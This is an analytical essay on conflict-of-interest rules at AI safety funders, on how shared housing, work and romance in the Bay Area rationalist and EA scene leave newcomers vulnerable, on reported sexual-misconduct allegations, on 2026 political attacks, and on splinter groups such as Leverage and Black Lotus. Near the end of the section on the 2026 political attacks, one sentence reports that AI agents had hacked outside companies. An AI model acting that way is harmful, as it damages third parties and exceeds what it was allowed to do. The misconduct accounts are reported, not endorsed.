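In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund had no detailed rules on conflicts of interest. According to the discussion *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a member with a possible conflict left a comment in the application spreadsheet. The others decided whether that member should withdraw from voting, and so far they had always agreed with the member's own view on this. Any member could also veto a grant.

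Habryka, a member of the fund, posted a draft of stricter rules in February 2020. He expected many grants to go to people the members already knew, so he wanted members to withdraw from few decisions and the fund to disclose a lot publicly. Members would have to withdraw from decisions about a current partner, a partner from the past year or a close relative. They could vote on a grant to a housemate, but the fund would disclose the tie if it made the grant. The same rule would apply to an older romance that had lasted more than two weeks or three dates, and to a "metamour", the partner of one's partner.

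Several readers found this too lax. Will Bradshaw thought a close friendship or active collaboration should require recusal. An anonymous commenter could not imagine voting objectively about a housemate, especially one in desperate need of money, and doubted that people in general could. Ben Pace disagreed, saying that chief executives often live with or befriend their closest staff and still dismiss them when necessary.

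Pace's comparison has a weakness. A chief executive who keeps an incompetent friend on staff will usually see the company suffer, but a fund that supports a friend's research on existential risk may never find out whether the research helped.

Habryka replied that group houses vary greatly. He had lived in houses with more than 18 people and spent less time with many of those housemates than with casual acquaintances. He suggested treating households of up to about seven people differently from larger ones.

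#### What a recused person may still say

Jonas Vollmer, who later headed EA Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund, thought recusal did little harm, because the recused member could still supply information and the rest would have to investigate more thoroughly. In Habryka's experience, recused people stop arguing for a grant, and nobody else then knows enough to make the case. He thought this punished applicants for getting to know grant-makers, and grant-makers for getting to know promising projects.

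He also worried about the opposite outcome, in which the other members simply took the recused person's word and their votes showed only how much they trusted that person. Larks agreed that this would be an empty recusal, and noted that a US Supreme Court justice who withdraws from a case also stays out of the discussion. Larks wanted the remaining members to research the application themselves, but Habryka said they were part-time and could spend no more than about an hour together on each grant.

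#### What should be public

Some people who otherwise wanted stricter rules objected to publicly disclosing past romantic relationships. One warned that applicants might stay away to protect their privacy, or feel pressured to reveal something they would later regret. Others thought words such as "metamour" and mentions of drug use would alarm cautious donors. A commenter suggested that members could recuse themselves privately, which would avoid both the bias and the publicity.

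The draft's author defended the blunt wording. In another copy of the thread, a commenter who seems to be Habryka attributed more than half of the most concrete conflict-related abuses of power they had seen, inside and outside effective altruism, to romantic relationships. According to *Request for Feedback*, vague policies had done almost nothing about these abuses. The commenter offered to discuss the details only in private, so outsiders can't check the figure. But it is a good reason to name romance explicitly, since a phrase like "important social relationships" lets each reader decide what counts.

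Vollmer later posted an interim policy for EA Funds that adopted most of what critics wanted on recusal. By default, members withdraw from discussion and voting when the applicant is a partner, housemate, close friend or close colleague. They also lose access to the evaluation document, so that the other members can write frankly, but they can still answer questions as a referee would. The policy doesn't require the fund to publish conflicts, and members can declare one without saying what kind of relationship it involves.

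| Tie to the applicant | Habryka's 2020 draft | One EA Funds manager's later practice |
|---|---|---|
| Current partner | Recusal | Recusal |
| Housemate | Public disclosure | Very likely recusal |
| Close friend | Disclosure | Probably recusal |
| Ordinary friend | Nothing required | Disclosure |

The final column describes one manager's own habits, which others may not share. Wise is slightly more lenient about housemates and suggests disclosure without recusal. She also advises grant-makers not to date anyone they have funded, at least until one of them has changed roles, so that nobody starts or stays in a relationship for the sake of a grant.

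### Why a small field makes recusal hard

The Hewlett Foundation's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2020) bars directors, advisers and staff from taking part in any decision where they have a conflict. A large foundation that funds many causes can usually find someone else to decide, but in AI safety the other possible reviewers may also have lived with the applicant.

Suppose a fund has n reviewers, and each has a probability q of having a tie to the applicant that requires recusal. If the ties are independent, the chance that every reviewer has one is qⁿ. The chance that at least one reviewer is free is therefore:

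1 − qⁿ

With three reviewers and q = 0.6, the chance that at least one is free of conflicts is 1 − 0.216, or about 0.78. But a committee should have more than one reviewer, and the chance that at least two are free is only 0.35. Habryka similarly predicted that if friendships required recusal at his fund, there would "very frequently" be only one person left to vote.

The calculation is also too optimistic because reviewers from one social circle tend to know the same applicants. In the extreme case, either all of them have a tie to the applicant or none do, and the chance of finding a reviewer without one falls to 1 − q, or 0.4, no matter how many people from that circle are added.

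| Reviewers (n) | At least one free, independent ties | At least two free, independent ties | At least one free, one shared circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

(In every case q = 0.6. The figures are illustrative, since no fund has published its own.)

Real funds fall somewhere between having reviewers with independent ties and having reviewers who all know the same people, and they can gain a lot from one outsider. If one of the three reviewers has only a 10% chance of a tie, the chance that at least one reviewer has no tie rises to 96% when ties are independent, and to 94% when the other two always know the same people. An anonymous commenter on *Request for Feedback* recommended choosing members with fewer social and romantic links to the Bay Area. Habryka replied that he was already the only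 member who lived there.

Expertise is an obstacle as well as geography, because a reviewer has to understand the work. Habryka said that for most of the fund's grants, only one or two members knew enough about the project to judge it. The first two rows of the table are then the relevant ones, even if the committee has five members. An outsider can vote, but may have to rely on the recused insider to understand the project.

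### Outside boards and separate judges

Some participants in the 2020 debate wanted an outside board to rule on difficult conflicts. Hobbs described a simpler version from the Australian Public Service, where staff report any possible conflict to a senior manager, who decides how to handle it and keeps a confidential record. The process could take one exchange of emails. Habryka had raised the idea of a board himself, but feared adding another group with even less time than the fund. He thought organisations with many boards often spread responsibility so widely that nobody feels accountable.

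The interim policy at EA Funds gives that role to each fund's chair. If recusals leave nobody able to assess an application, the fund tries to pass it to another good grant-maker. If that fails, the managers may proceed despite the conflict. Vollmer's example was a technical AI safety project whose only knowledgeable reviewer was the applicant's housemate. The managers would discuss the case carefully, perhaps involve the trustees, and might still make the grant.

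#### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several people to judge the same applications separately. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes twelve "recommenders" working in three tracks on behalf of Jaan Tallinn. Each estimated how much good each additional amount of money given to an applicant would do, then revised the estimates after talking with the others. Tallinn made similar estimates of how much to rely on each recommender. Software combined the numbers, and Tallinn could adjust the results.

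The system favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, even if the others are indifferent. In 2024 recommenders in the main track recommended $639,000 for the MATS training programme, while those in the other two tracks recommended nothing. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant they dislike, as two did that year with a grant to the Charter Cities Institute. A recusal therefore hurts an applicant less than it would on a committee that has to agree, because another enthusiastic recommender can still get the project funded.

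Zvi Mowshowitz was a recommender in an earlier round that gave out $9.6 million. The recommenders began by voting on every conflict they had declared. A conflicted member could answer questions about the applicant, but could not join the discussion or direct money to the applicant. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from Lightcone's application, although he wasn't sure this was necessary. He thought his recusal cost Lightcone a decent amount of money, since he would have supported the application.

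He also noticed that applicants had an incentive to associate with insiders without getting close enough to create a clear conflict, because a recommender who knew them slightly could vouch for them, while a close friend had to stay silent. Any rule with a fixed threshold has this effect, which rewards people who spend time at the same offices and parties as the judges.

Knowing an applicant matters more when recommenders have little time. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a former recommender praised the idea of competing judges but called the fund's version bad. The fund had asked recommenders to score their interest in 150 to 200 applications in one hour, or 18 to 24 seconds each. At that speed, applicants whose names a recommender already knows have a real advantage. Mowshowitz similarly found that recommenders relied heavily on impressions they had formed earlier.

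Some of the people who recommend grants also lead AI safety organizations. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine recommenders, including Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI. The fund had recommended $54,000 for MIRI the year before. Three other recommenders stayed anonymous, as half had in 2024. Anonymity protects recommenders from lobbying by friends, but it also prevents outsiders from checking their ties.

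Several funders would be a stronger safeguard than several recommenders who all advise Tallinn, because an applicant whom one fund can't judge fairly could go to another. But the funds also support one another. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $522,000 for Longview Philanthropy and $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, both of which make grants themselves. The field therefore has fewer independent sources of money than it has funds.

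### Whether insiders judge the work best

Critics disagree about what is most worrying. Benjamin Hoffman argued in 2017 that the low price of a seat on OpenAI's board, $30 million, was a sign that OpenAI wanted something other than money. Its backers had already pledged far more, so he thought the company was mainly getting Open Philanthropy's public support. On this view, a friendly funder gives away its independence as well as its money. A critic could object to the grant for this reason even while fully accepting the disclosure about the house.

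One LessWrong critic thought that friendships between senior people at Open Philanthropy and Anthropic were a more serious conflict than money, and that they helped explain Open Philanthropy's reluctance to support people who want to stop AI companies. Press reports have described the network around the Constellation office as an influence on both Anthropic and AI regulation, and political opponents of the AI safety movement made similar complaints in 2026. These ties are real, but they don't show why a funder rejected a particular project, because someone with no friends at Anthropic would make the same choice if they thought stopping AI companies was impractical.

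Defenders argue that funders would make worse decisions without insiders. Open Philanthropy has described its approach as "hits-based giving", which accepts many failures for a few great successes. It looks for staff with strong connections in a field, so they are sometimes friends with the best grant candidates. Habryka gave the example of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington. He believed that people at Open Philanthropy had worked on the projects that grew into it, and so were the best informed about whether to fund it.

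A hypothetical example shows why this argument appeals to funders. If one of twenty possible grants is worth 100 and the others are worth 1 each, the total is 119. A recusal rule that happens to block the best grant would lose 84% of the value, while a lax rule that wastes five of the small ones would lose about 4%.

In the example, a bad grant does no harm beyond wasting money. But a grant in AI safety can do harm, for instance by helping a company build dangerous systems sooner. If one of those five bad grants did harm worth 100, the lax rule would be the worse one. Some critics think the grant to OpenAI did this kind of harm. One participant in the debate on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that it is hard to tell whether work on extinction risks helps or harms, so an applicant's friend can easily deceive themselves about a project. This participant would rather lose a project than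 fund one that passed only because of a close friend's vote.

The economist Danielle Li found a related trade-off in grant review at the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area of research, and the information slightly outweighed the bias. That supports using insiders as reviewers. But Li measured scholarly ties, and a reviewer who has cited an applicant's papers has much less at stake than one who lives with the applicant.

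### Whether ties have changed any grants

No published study shows whether personal ties changed the outcome of AI safety grants. The OpenAI case establishes a conflict of interest, but not that Open Philanthropy would have refused an identical organisation where its staff had no friends. Mowshowitz's account is stronger evidence of an effect, since he believed that a recusal had cost Lightcone money. However, it is one recommender's guess about what he would otherwise have done, and it concerns a rule meant to prevent bias.

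A fund could test whether personal ties affect its grants by having outsiders rate a sample of old applications with the names removed. If applicants with ties to the reviewers had won grants more often than strangers with equal ratings, the ties probably mattered. The fund would still have to compare how the projects turned out to learn whether its reviewers had been biased or had known something useful. If, among projects that barely won funding, those by friends did worse than those by strangers, the reviewers had probably set a lower bar for their friends.

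The Long-Term Future Fund did not reveal who had applied or whom it had turned down, so outsiders could not check its rejections for conflicts of interest. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, planned to write conflict statements only for successful applicants. He called it "a bit sad" that this left many decisions without accountability, but didn't know what else to do. One commenter suggested sending rejected applicants a short explanation, including any conflicts, which they could publish if they wished.

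## When work, housing and romance overlap

Recusal rules keep a reviewer's feelings about an applicant out of a grant decision, but they do little for a junior person who falls out with someone senior at home or after a party. In the Bay Area scene, that senior person may be a colleague, a friend of the leaseholder and a partner's former partner, so turning them down or complaining about them can put the junior person's work, housing and relationships at risk at once.

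### What it costs to say no

A hypothetical newcomer to Berkeley has two months left on a six-month grant and $3,000 in savings. She rents a room from a close friend of the researcher who supervises her. All her local friends live in her house or work in her office, and she is dating one of them. The researcher will write the only reference she can use for her next grant. One evening he makes a pass at her, and she turns him down.

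He may take it well, and nothing else happens. If he resents it, she has to think about every tie that depends on him. A colleague on the same project with $30,000 saved, an earlier career in software and old friends in San Francisco would have much less to lose in the same quarrel.

| What a quarrel could cost | Newcomer on a short grant | Colleague with savings and friends outside |
|---|---|---|
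| Income | Ends in two months, with no reference for the next grant | Returns to software, with references from old employers |
| Home | A new room needs about $3,400 for the first month and a deposit, $400 more than she has | Rents separately and keeps the flat |
| Friends | Nearly all hear his side of the story | Old friends have never met him |
| Partner | Has to choose between her and the house | Has no connection to the project |

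Suppose the newcomer has a 10% chance of losing each of four things: her job, her home, her friends and her reference. If each depends on a different, unconnected person, the chance of losing all four is one in 10,000. If they all depend on the researcher, it could be as high as one in ten. The average number of losses is 0.4 either way, but losing everything together is much worse than losing the same things at different times, because people who lose a job or a home can usually turn to their friends for help.

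A person's BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", is the best option they have if talks fail. Elizabeth Van Nostrand told Brennan, when she compared how people fare in troubled groups, "There isn't a substitute for a good BATNA." Without an agreement, the newcomer would have to borrow money and leave the region, while her colleague would face an awkward month.

Beliefs about AI can make other careers look worse than they are. Brennan points out that people who expect AI to end humanity soon may see no point in becoming a nurse or a novelist. Many of them lack the skills for technical research or policy work, so they attach themselves to any project that seems likely to help. The lucky ones are repeatedly rejected or move between small grants and badly run nonprofits. They could often earn a living elsewhere, but leaving the field would feel like giving up on the world.

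Silence also weakens the deterrent that a close community is supposed to provide. In the repeated game described earlier, honesty was the better choice for anyone who valued the next round at least 0.2 times as much as the present one, as long as four people would learn of any cheating. If victims speak up only one time in ten, that threshold rises to about 0.71. A network that spreads news quickly therefore protects its members only if they can report cheating without losing too much themselves.

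### The investigations by TIME and Bloomberg

Charlotte Alter interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists, and people who lived among them, for a TIME investigation published in February 2023. Seven women told her about misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Much of it allegedly happened in the Bay Area, and some in three other states and abroad. The investigation focused on effective altruism, but the women partly blamed the movement's overlap with rationalist groups.

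TIME corroborated the accounts with other people involved, with people the women had told shortly afterwards, and with documents and screenshots from the time. These checks make it much less likely that the accounts were invented later, though they can't always establish what happened between two people in private. Many of the women asked for anonymity because a small number of people and organisations control the best jobs. Whatever the truth of each allegation, their concern that complaining could hurt their careers is some evidence for the mechanism in the newcomer's example.

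In several accounts, work and sex were hard to separate. One woman described an influential man whose role included steering promising students towards sought-after jobs. He arranged for her to fly to Britain for an interview, and she was surprised to learn that he expected her to stay in his home. She said that when she arrived, he told her he needed to masturbate before seeing her.

Sonia Joseph said that in 2018, when she was 22 and still in college, she had dinner with a prominent man in AI who was nearly twice her age. According to Joseph, he argued that "pedophilic relationships" between very young women and older men were a good way to pass on knowledge, and she felt that he was grooming her. Her roommate confirmed hearing about the dinner from her. Joseph told TIME that she had moved away from effective altruism partly because of how it treated women. She later spent a summer in Berkeley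 for the MATS programme, which suggests how hard it is for someone who works on AI safety to avoid this scene altogether.

In March 2023 Ellen Huet described similar problems among the rationalists themselves in Bloomberg Businessweek. One woman recalled that a rationalist man had introduced her to another as "perfect ratbait" ("rat" is short for rationalist). When she asked about stories of sexual misconduct by male leaders, her peers dismissed them as minor compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse. She later dated an AI researcher in the community, accused him of sexual misconduct and filed a report with the San Francisco police. The report doesn't establish what he did.

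The argument that a researcher's work outweighs the harm he does to a colleague can look rigorous if nobody checks it. Suppose his friends believe he lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is worth 8,000 lives on average, far more than any harm he could do to one colleague. But his friends have no way of measuring this effect. Their estimate also leaves out the work of the people he drives away and assumes that nobody else could do his job. One of Brennan's interviewees similarly complained that appeals to the greater good can be used to justify "an awful lot".

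#### How people answered

Julia Wise of CEA told TIME that she had received about 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious harassment. She acknowledged that some people had been treated badly but questioned whether the movement was responsible, since some of the accused had only attended an event years earlier. She said it was hard to tell a community problem from "a Bay Area problem".

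We can't calculate a rate from her 20 complaints because nobody knows how many victims stayed silent or exactly how many people were in the community. More than 6,000 people attended effective altruist conferences in 2022, but some went to several and many members went to none. The women thought the problem was especially bad in effective altruism because people who believe they are saving humanity can use that belief to excuse how they treat those around them. That could plausibly make abuse last longer, but it doesn't show that abuse is more common.

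In *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023), a journalist at Vox's Future Perfect who considered themselves part of the movement called the accounts of sexual misconduct "horrifying and infuriating" and asked whether the movement could police itself.

#### A house that had to judge its own leader

TIME's most detailed case concerns a Victorian house in San Francisco. About a third of its residents were effective altruists, and the house often hosted the movement's events but had no formal tie to it. A man and a woman ran the house together, signed the lease and managed the rent.

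In late 2021 an ex-girlfriend of the male leader went to the female leader and accused him of sexual misconduct. The female leader, who said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent, recommended that he step down. According to both women, the other residents then turned on her. The man denied both allegations. He said his former girlfriend had first accused him months after a messy breakup, and that the other leader was using the accusations to keep control of the house. Both women filed police reports. The police confirmed this but did not say what they had done about the reports.

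The residents discussed the matter in a shared document. One wrote that between 1% and 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, so the chance of living with someone who had done something horrible was between 27% and 96%. The second range matches the chance of at least one such person in a group of about 31 (1 − 0.99³¹ ≈ 0.27 and 1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 0.96).

The arithmetic is right, but the residents needed to know how likely it was that this particular man had done what two women said he had. Under Bayes' theorem, with an invented starting rate of 5%, an accusation that is ten times as likely when a person is guilty as when he is innocent would raise the probability to about 34%. People could reasonably dispute the factor of ten, but a calculation that leaves out the accusation gives every resident the same probability of guilt.

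A resident brought in a mediator known in the community for handling such cases. The female leader recalled the mediator saying that nobody should ever go to the police and that the worst possible outcome was the end of the man's career. The mediator told TIME that others had misrepresented her words. She said that she believed all the women, and that she often advises against involving the police because it can be unhelpful and distressing for victims. She had heard that the female leader was using the allegations to seize power and recommended that both leaders resign, but only the man did.

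In another dispute, the same mediator was romantically involved with the accused man while speaking to both sides. She did not consider this an official mediation. His accuser said that friends soon cut her off in similarly worded text messages. Whatever the merits of either accusation, the residents and the mediator were too close to the accused to be credible judges. An outsider would probably have understood their circle less well but could have ruled against either side without losing a housemate or partner.

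### Polyamory, drugs and power

Some of the women told TIME that polyamory had helped make the movement hostile to them. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, who moved to San Francisco and joined effective altruist meetups, said that men at informal gatherings tried three times in one year to persuade her to join their "polycules", networks of people connected through shared partners. She said that when she declined, they shamed or pressured her and presented monogamy as less rational.

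TIME also noted that many people, including many women, willingly share partners. It found no current data on how common this is in effective altruism. A former data scientist in the movement estimated about 30%, but that figure doesn't measure misconduct.

Polyamory makes overlapping ties more common, even when everyone behaves well. Someone with three partners, each of whom has two other partners, is connected through romance to nine people, while someone in a monogamous couple is connected to one. In a field of a few hundred people, some of those nine will probably be colleagues or housemates, so a breakup can affect people who had no part in it. Monogamous couples who work together have the same problem on a smaller scale.

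A consensual relationship of any kind is a private matter until one person can affect the other's job, grant or home. Then even a polite request may be hard to refuse. Repeating a request after a refusal is wrong even without such power, but power makes the requests much harder to escape. The dispute over Nonlinear, an effective altruist organisation whose employees lived and travelled with their employers, showed that living arrangements can blur the line between work and private life even without romance.

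Drugs require a similar distinction, though many are also illegal. One of Brennan's interviewees described a kind of cult in which ten close friends share a house with blackout curtains and "a lot of MDMA" and talk endlessly about their ideas. Brennan thinks most rationalist groups like this are a harmless waste of time. An interviewee from Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, counted coerced drug-taking among the camp's harms. The danger is greatest when the person offering drugs also leads the group or controls who may stay.

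### How closed the circle is

How hard it is for a newcomer to leave depends partly on how many people she knows outside the scene. Relying on one circle for both company and judgement keeps that number low. Shared terms like "lightcone" and "P(doom)" add to this insularity. They save time among people who know them, but make it harder to describe a problem to a sister or a lawyer.

People can also use the vocabulary against someone who complains. After an incident of harassment, Gopalakrishnan posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2022 that the movement's culture was hostile to women. One commenter said the post would "pollute the epistemic environment", meaning that it would make people's beliefs less accurate, and another called it bigoted against polyamorous people. She took the post down. She told TIME that members learn to override their gut feelings as irrational, and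 that this makes it easier to explain away an injustice.

People who distrust outside experts may still defer to someone else. Brennan describes people who conclude that society is wrong about something, realise they can't do better themselves, and look for someone else to tell them what is right. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher whose 2021 account of MIRI started a long dispute, told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." If ten friends all got their AI timelines from the same forecaster, their agreement adds no evidence beyond that forecaster's opinion.

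There is also a lot of evidence that the community is not closed to outside views. Members argue in public, often harshly, including about the community's own failures. Brennan reports that Yudkowsky surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages social isolation. Effective altruists have widely criticised their own habit of deferring to senior members. Many rationalists work at universities or large technology companies, where they meet people outside the community. Rationalists' distrust of official advice has sometimes served them well, as when they recommended masks early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

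These observations are compatible because a community can be open to arguments while its members depend heavily on one another. A person may read critics of rationalism every morning and still have nobody outside the community to stay with. Having someone outside to stay with matters more than reading critics when a person is deciding whether to report a housemate, and some members have this option while others don't.

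### The political attacks of 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone. Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an American essay, reports that the post drew more than 100 million views in 24 hours and that Evan Hubinger publicly confirmed that people inside Anthropic held this belief.

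Right-wing commentators suspected a coordinated campaign. According to the online activist DataRepublican, in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, they traced the funding of nonprofits such as METR, which tests AI models, and kept finding links to effective altruism. DataRepublican then mapped the whole network.

The Trump administration soon joined the criticism. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes a Defense Department post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, called the movement's ideology dystopian. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump adviser, said its organisations were part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Trump called fears of AI a hoax.

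Later that month, a memo by a Trump political adviser began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that the adviser, who doesn't work at the White House, portrayed effective altruism as a cultish fringe that puts "shrimp over families". The memo named Dario Amodei among the people who built the network and called the family and funding ties around Anthropic "the Anthropic knot". News reports have since called it a White House memo, which overstates its official standing.

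The New York Post had been making similar accusations since the spring. In May, its article *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists embedded* (2026) claimed that the movement had placed more than 80 journalists in newsrooms to spread its philosophy. A supporter argued in *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece* that the newspaper had got nearly every sentence wrong. One of the Post's examples was the columnist Ezra Klein asking readers for donations, which he did openly in The New York Times. The Vox article is another reason to doubt the story of secret propaganda, since its author disclosed belonging to the movement while criticising it.

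#### The movement's replies

*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026) carries Agence France-Presse interviews with effective altruists from around the time of their New York conference in October. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that the movement's ideas were strange enough for people to sincerely misunderstand and that members should explain them better. He added that global health had received much more money than AI for many years. Others stressed that the movement has no leader and that its members interpret its values differently.

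Effective altruism has no leader who can order people to agree, which is a good reply to the charge that the whole movement is a cult. But the lack of a leader also helps explain TIME's findings, because nobody can expel a harasser from every house and party. Wise had said it was hard to know how common misconduct was without an official leadership, a list of members or a formal complaints process.

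Matthew Adelstein, a supporter of the movement, joked to Fortune (2025) that a cult devoted to saving 50,000 lives a year would be "some cult". But an organisation can save lives and still mistreat its staff. He argued more convincingly that rich people's concern about AI isn't evidence against the danger.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #189* that opponents were attacking anyone associated with AI safety to make the subject partisan. An Economist editorial, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, partly agreed, accusing critics of attacking the people instead of their arguments. It called the cult charge "too crude" but agreed with critics that effective altruists reach some odd conclusions.

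#### Which charges hold up

Funders and AI companies do have ties, as Holden Karnofsky's career and marriage show, and effective altruists were among Anthropic's early staff and funders. But the Amodeis say they do not identify with the movement. The memo also listed abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds" without directly linking Dario Amodei to any of them, so readers could easily blame him for views nobody had shown he held.

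The personal allegations also deserve to be taken seriously, but some critics generalize them to everyone. *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026) describes other AI safety workers as, in effect, a smokescreen for a core group around Yudkowsky. The essay is persuasive about his influence. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people at OpenAI in advanced AI and had been critical in the decision to start the company. But his influence is not evidence about anyone's sex life, and more than half of respondents to LessWrong's 2024 census preferred monogamy. A few small groups in the community became abusive, but most AI safety researchers never belonged to them.

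Ian Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026) makes a more careful case that a small subculture with a troubled history now asks the public to trust it about AI. According to Huxiu's summary of the essay, members find it hard to refuse sexual advances without losing their whole social network. That fits the newcomer's situation and some of the accounts in TIME, but it overstates the pressure on someone with friends and work elsewhere. The summary also says that a core circle of 40 or 50 people lacks safeguards against conflicts of interest. Several funders have written recusal rules, so it would be fairer to criticize what those rules fail to cover.

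Critics disagree about the community's politics. Duncan stresses its links with Peter Thiel and writers hostile to democracy, while Trump's allies see it as a project of liberal globalists. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, written from the left, criticises the movement for giving the ultrarich a moral excuse to accumulate power, though it also says some members fund worthy projects. Each side can find examples to support its view because the movement includes billionaires, vegans and former Thiel grantees.

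None of these criticisms can show that AI is safe. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* calls the popular versions of these ideas absurd. Its author is troubled that so many people who warn about AI hold them, but refuses to conclude that AI is fine. Even if every allegation about Berkeley's houses were true, the behaviour of AI systems would still need separate testing. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also called for slower development that September, after AI agents had hacked outside companies.

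The scrutiny continued into late November, when Omni's *Amodeis "sekt"* summarised a Washington Post investigation that described Anthropic's culture as almost cult-like. The political fight has probably made it harder to complain inside the community. A woman who reports a colleague now has to consider that his enemies may use her story against AI safety as a whole. Friends who might have believed her also have a new reason to ask her to keep quiet.

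## Closed groups that split off: Leverage, Black Lotus and the Zizians

People who call the rationalist community a cult usually have in mind a few small groups that formed inside it or at its edge. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen with very strange beliefs, and leaves some unnamed because they seem to have done no real harm. Three have drawn serious accusations: Leverage Research, a research organisation; Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival; and the Zizians, whom authorities have linked to six violent deaths.

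Much of what outsiders know about life inside these groups comes from ten interviews Brennan conducted as an insider. The interviewees were not a representative sample, and they could say the least about the Zizians, who have no known former members.

### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders started Leverage in 2011 to improve the world by the most effective means its members could find. It became best known for psychological research meant to make people more capable. The researchers lived and worked in shared houses, first in Brooklyn and then in Oakland, where they hosted the effective altruism summit of 2013.

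Leverage's central idea was Connection Theory, which claimed to explain how a person's goals, beliefs and other mental processes fit together. In "charting", researchers drew a diagram of these connections to find the source of a problem. In "belief reporting", someone firmly resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. According to Brennan, people then tried to live by the simple model of the mind that these methods produced. Someone who reported not loving their partner might end the relationship, even if they had only been irritated that day.

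Belief reporting had no outside check. If someone who had been kind to their partner for years reported feeling no love, the report counted for more under the method than the years of kindness. A researcher could misunderstand a colleague's mind for months, because nothing exposed the mistake the way a crash exposes a programmer's misunderstanding of a program.

The researchers noticed that Connection Theory was incomplete and tried other approaches, including bodywork, which treats the mind through touch and movement. They came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions and other unconscious signals. They first used "demons" as a metaphor for these processes, but many gradually came to believe that the occult was a real way to influence the unconscious. Beliefs about demons or magic complicated even decisions about who would pick up the groceries,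 and factions eventually fought one another with rituals.

#### How members came to depend on it

Leverage arranged its researchers' meals and transport and handled their mail. Most researchers found friends and partners inside the group. In "debugging" sessions, one person examined another's mind. When hours of this brought on a mental health crisis, Leverage looked after the person. Some members could hardly manage on their own after they left.

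Brennan describes these arrangements as mostly well meant. Living together saved money, and Leverage disliked firing people, so it moved those who fitted badly to another research group. This kept them housed, but it also kept people where they were being harmed or were harming others. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might be losing sleep to panic attacks from a session they had been through themselves.

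Leverage's research groups kept their work secret from each other, so the healthier ones could not tell what was happening in the rest. The wider community made the isolation worse. At parties, Leverage members had to defend their employer instead of making small talk, and many stopped going. Brennan therefore advises friends of people in such groups to keep having normal conversations with them rather than demanding that they justify the group.

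#### Curzi's account and the replies

The original organisation broke up in 2019. Two years later, an anonymous post, *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, set out facts that people close to Leverage knew but nobody had collected in public. The writer, who had friends among the former members, denied wanting to discredit them. The writer posted it because Anders was seeking money in a new field, the study of scientific and economic progress, where funders would not have heard the gossip that had warned people in the right social circle.

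Zoe Curzi, a former member, published *My Experience with Leverage Research* on Medium on 13 October 2021, according to the EA Forum's entry on the organisation. She described psychological harm that lasted after she left. On 23 October Anders discussed Leverage with Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, and a transcript followed in November. In December Leverage's former head of operations, who writes as Cathleen, published a long defence of the project. Many later posts, including one from April 2026, link to the LessWrong discussion *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*.

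Curzi and Cathleen may both have described their own experiences accurately. Brennan's interviewees said that some research groups stayed basically normal to the end, while in others everyone was both a victim and a perpetrator. They did not blame any one person. A former member's good experience is therefore weak evidence of how a colleague in another group fared, especially since the groups kept secrets from each other.

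Leverage still exists as a smaller institute that studies the early stages of science. According to *About Leverage Research*, its reorganisation introduced set working hours, clear reporting lines, more public communication and a separation between work and personal life. These changes address many of the conditions that Brennan's interviewees described. *About Leverage Research* also lists a programme that still draws on the older research by sharing the introspection methods of 2011 to 2019 with outside researchers, who can test them without living with the people who invented them.

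### Black Lotus

Brent Dill led Black Lotus, a volunteer camp at Burning Man, an annual festival in the Nevada desert. Its members shared several frameworks, including the role-playing game *Mage: The Ascension*, in which magicians reshape reality through belief. They hoped these ideas would help them see past social conventions and take charge of their lives. Dill supposedly understood the ideas best, which gave him a great deal of control over the others.

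Dill also taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others. In his view, men act mostly to get sex, and women to get resources for their children. When an outsider was popular, he would find or invent ways that person had exploited someone weaker. One of Brennan's interviewees considered this teaching the camp's worst harm, worse than its sexual boundary violations, and took a long time to trust people again. The teaching also protected Dill, because his followers could dismiss any outsider's warning by attributing it to a selfish motive.

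Dill persuaded some members that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. If that were true, it would be worth giving almost any amount of time or money to help him recover, and some felt that this extended to sex. The argument held as long as he stayed depressed and promised future work.

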